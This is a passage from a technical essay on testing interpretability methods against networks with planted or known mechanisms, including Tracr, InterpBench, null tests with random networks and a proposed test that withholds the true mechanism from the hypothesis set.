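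*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations that treat each token separately become MLPs, and operations that select some tokens and average a value over them become attention heads.

One example is the network that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which HYVE had to explain. Its program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, selects all the tokens up to the current one, and averages the marks over them. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

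1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each part comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the activation vector, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled fraction network, each token's vector has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Researchers therefore know what the network computes and where, so they can check a method's answer against the program.

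Trained networks pack many features into the same few dimensions, whereas in a compiled network most weights are zero and each variable has its own direction. RASP also can't express components that only make a token more or less likely, as many heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit do. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar".

Making the networks more realistic can make the known answer less accurate. Lindner and colleagues trained a compiled sorting network to work with shorter vectors, and rewarded it for matching the original's output at every layer. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate on-off direction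 for each position, so the program's labels no longer described the network exactly.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took a different route to realism. They start from a compiled program A and train an ordinary transformer N to follow it. Each variable X of the program gets its own head or MLP, V, and training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

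- **Behaviour:** the difference between N(b) and the right answer for input b.
- **Interchange:** the difference between N(b; V ← s) and A(b; X ← s), the program's prediction for the same swap.
- **Strictness:** the difference between N(b; U ← s) and the right answer for b, where U is any part of the network that has no variable.

Networks trained with an earlier method, which lacked the strictness loss, passed all the interchange tests, but parts outside the intended circuit also affected their answers. With the strictness loss, swaps outside the circuit made little difference to the answers. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed every test of both kinds on held-out inputs. The full collection has 86 networks, including one built around a simplified IOI circuit.

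The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of naturally trained ones, but the known answer is a little less certain than Tracr's. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero, some outputs changed. They concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", although replacing activations with zeros is an unreliable test. The training also controls only whole heads and MLPs, so it doesn't determine how an MLP computes its variable.

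Researchers have mostly used planted mechanisms to test whether a method can select the correct mechanism from a set that contains it. For example, when they run a circuit search on InterpBench, the true circuit is one of the subgraphs the search can return. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) includes a similar experiment with planted interactions between components. It assumes that the terms available to the method include the correct interactions, and acknowledges that natural mechanisms may violate this assumption.

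### Networks with nothing to find

A network with random weights tests something else: whether a method reports a mechanism where there is none. The null test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares an explanation's score on the real network, T, with the scores the same method achieves on B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

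The paper applies this test to probes on the language model BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Layers that fail the test may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

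The choice of random copy therefore matters. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations or use a partly trained network, and each of these tests something slightly different.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. They scored the features with a common automated procedure. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes the feature. It then uses the description to judge whether the marked words in a text show where the feature is active.

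On the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A random transformer still represents different words differently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to a single word, and that feature is easy to describe accurately. The procedure did reject one control, in which every occurrence of a word got fresh random noise instead of a consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The autoencoders had found different features in the two kinds of network, but the usual score didn't reflect this. Sutter's perfect alignments on random models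 give a similar reason for caution about interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Random networks are a weak test of detection, however, because they can't do the task. A network that does the task well by an unlisted method is more worrying. A clock explanation of a pizza network would probably pass the null test easily, since it fits that network far better than it would fit random weights.

### Withholding the truth

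A direct test would give a method the same problem twice, once with the true mechanism among the candidates and once without it:

1. Take a network with a known mechanism and list several candidates, including the true one. The false candidates should also solve the task. Otherwise, anyone could reject them by comparing their answers with the network's.
2. Run the method on the full list.
3. Replace the true candidate with another false one and run the method again. The list stays the same length, so its length gives nothing away.
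4. Record each time whether the method reports that nothing fits, using a rule fixed in advance.

For the fraction network, a good false candidate would count the "x" tokens and all the tokens separately, then divide the first count by the second. It would always give the right answer but use different intermediate variables than the network does.

Researchers have to adapt the test for methods without an explicit list of hypotheses. For a circuit search, they could leave a necessary attention head out of the graph. For distributed alignment search (DAS), they could plant a variable in a curved form that no rotation can isolate. Agents are harder to test because researchers cannot delete a hypothesis from a language model. They would have to make the agent choose from a fixed list, or plant a mechanism unlike anything in its training data.

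No published study seems to have run this experiment on neural networks, although some have come close. Geng and colleagues compared built-in mechanisms with altered copies, but their scoring method always required choosing one of the two. Their automated searches may also have produced a natural example of a candidate set that lacks the true mechanism. On one InterpBench task, circuits from edge attribution patching (EAP) agreed with the network only 26 per cent of the time on average, compared with 100 per cent for circuits from EAP-IG. A team that had run only EAP might have had no good candidate to choose.

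The compact proofs for networks trained on S₅ come closest to such a test, though nobody designed them for this purpose. With only the coset explanation, the verifier in effect raised a correct alarm for every network. With the newer explanation, the low bounds on about 10 of the 55 networks that seemed to fit it (about 18 per cent) would count as false alarms. But the same team proposed the explanation and decided which networks fitted it, so the true mechanism is less certain than in a network where it was planted.

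### What silence would be worth

Suppose researchers run the test on 84 networks, the number of InterpBench networks Khan and colleagues used to test agents, and the method raises an alarm in 60 cases when the true mechanism is missing from the hypothesis set and in 10 when it is present.

| Invented results | Truth withheld | Truth present |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 10 |
| No alarm | 24 | 74 |

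The method catches 71 per cent of missing mechanisms and raises a false alarm 12 per cent of the time. To interpret its silence in a new case, we also need to know how often the truth is missing in practice. Suppose it is missing 30 per cent of the time. In 1,000 new analyses, 300 would then lack the true mechanism, and the method would stay silent in about 86 of them. It would also stay silent in about 617 of the other 700. The chance that the truth is missing, given silence, is therefore

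86 / (86 + 617) ≈ 12%

Silence lowers the chance from 30 to 12 per cent, while an alarm raises it to 72 per cent.

Both columns are necessary. A method that always raised the alarm would catch every missing mechanism, but its alarms would give no evidence that one was missing. If a method instead raised the alarm at random half the time, the chance that a mechanism was missing would stay at 30 per cent with or without an alarm.

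With only 84 networks, the two rates are uncertain. The detection rate could plausibly be from 61 to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 7 to 20 per cent, so the 12 per cent chance that the true mechanism is missing when the method raises no alarm could be from about 8 to 17 per cent. The assumption about how often the true mechanism is missing overall matters more. If it is missing 60 per cent of the time, the chance that it is missing when there is no alarm is 33 per cent. Nobody knows how often it is missing for published explanations, and planted networks can't be used to estimate this because their designers decide how often to leave it out.

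The detection rate also depends on how similar the false candidates are to the true mechanism. A method might always detect that a sorting network doesn't work by counting, but rarely detect that it uses a different sorting algorithm from the one proposed. Researchers should therefore report results separately for similar and dissimilar candidates.

### Planted hypotheses in data science

Researchers have measured something similar outside network analysis by planting causes in tables of data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested an agent called HypAgent on 15 large artificial tables containing 351 planted mechanisms, such as reasons customers leave a shop. In each round, HypAgent proposes six possible causes and measures how much of the variation in the outcome each one explains. It investigates the best one, subtracts what the accepted causes explain, and starts again. It stops when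 none of the six explains at least 2 per cent of the remaining variation.

HypAgent always stopped because a round produced no promising candidate. This happened after 20 to 36 of its 50 permitted investigations, when it had found only 51 per cent of the planted mechanisms, so a round without a promising candidate was poor evidence that it had found them all.

The 2 per cent threshold may be part of the reason. Suppose that half of all customers leave, and that one factor, present for half of them, raises the chance of leaving by six percentage points. The factor would explain only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in who leaves, so HypAgent would usually discard it.

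The paper also analyses the 172 mechanisms that HypAgent missed. In 53 cases it never identified a relevant variable. In the other 119 it identified the variable but got the form of the relationship wrong (87) or the size of the effect wrong (32). A size estimate counted as wrong if it was more than 10 per cent off.

When HypAgent gets the shape of a relationship wrong, its next step can remove the evidence of the mistake. After accepting a cause, it subtracts the average outcome in each fifth of the variable's range, whatever shape it has claimed. Suppose the newest and oldest customers leave most often, but HypAgent reports that departures rise steadily with age. The subtraction still removes most of the U-shaped pattern, so little is left to reveal the error. The paper doesn't report how many of the 87 errors this explains.

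*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests a hypothesis by the predictions it supports instead of relying on the remainder. Its benchmark, MechHypoBench, takes mechanisms from papers in 14 scientific fields and uses them to generate outcomes for real datasets. An agent studies some of the data and writes a hypothesis. A separate language model, which is given only the hypothesis, then predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

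| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.9 | 50.8 |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| No hypothesis | 16.7 | 16.8 |

On hard tasks, the best agent's hypotheses were only 11 points better than mismatched ones. The real gap is wider, because predictions based on mismatched hypotheses were much more confident when wrong. When Xie and colleagues gave two agents summaries of how the outcome varied with the conditions, the agents' scores rose by 10 points, which suggests that they had overlooked useful patterns in the data.

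Interpretability researchers could borrow this scoring method by asking someone who has never seen the network to predict the results of new interventions from the explanation alone. They would need to choose the threshold for rejecting an explanation carefully, because even the true mechanism, described in words, led to wrong predictions in 17 per cent of the hard comparisons. A rule that rejected every hypothesis with accuracy below 90 per cent would reject many true ones. MechHypoBench doesn't measure whether agents realise that their hypotheses are wrong.

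### Do results on planted mechanisms carry over?

EAP's poor performance on InterpBench may partly reflect how the mechanisms were planted. EAP depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the benchmark's networks had very small ones, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores. This gives some reason to doubt their description of InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that can't find the circuit in one of these tiny networks won't give faithful results on a large language model. Lindner and colleagues likewise warn that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have.

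Success on planted networks is also hard to transfer to trained language models. Each InterpBench network performs one small task, whereas a language model performs many. A planted network also follows its program almost perfectly, so the true candidate should score close to 100 per cent, and any shortfall is suspicious. In a trained network, even a good explanation leaves some errors. A threshold set on planted networks would therefore raise constant false alarms in trained ones, and a looser threshold would let more false explanations through. Both rates in the 84-network example would probably get worse.

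In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The model is a compromise between planted and natural networks. Researchers know the units from which each MLP builds its output, but they don't know the model's algorithms in advance because nobody planted them.

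The researchers then tested whether two methods could recover those units in one layer. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the layer's output with a normalised squared error of 0.038, and a transcoder, which predicts the output from the layer's input, had an error of 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions would score about 0.24.

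The transcoder had almost the same form as the layer it was imitating, so the right answer was in its hypothesis set. It found a different answer that fitted nearly as well. Some of the mismatch may come from rarely active neurons, which contribute little to the error. Still, a check based on reconstruction error would probably not have flagged either method.

Researchers could also run the withheld-truth test on trained networks whose mechanisms are now known. For example, they could include the clock formula for modular addition in a method's hypothesis set and withhold the pizza formula. They would need more than explained variance to detect the missing mechanism, because the clock formula fits some pizza networks almost perfectly.
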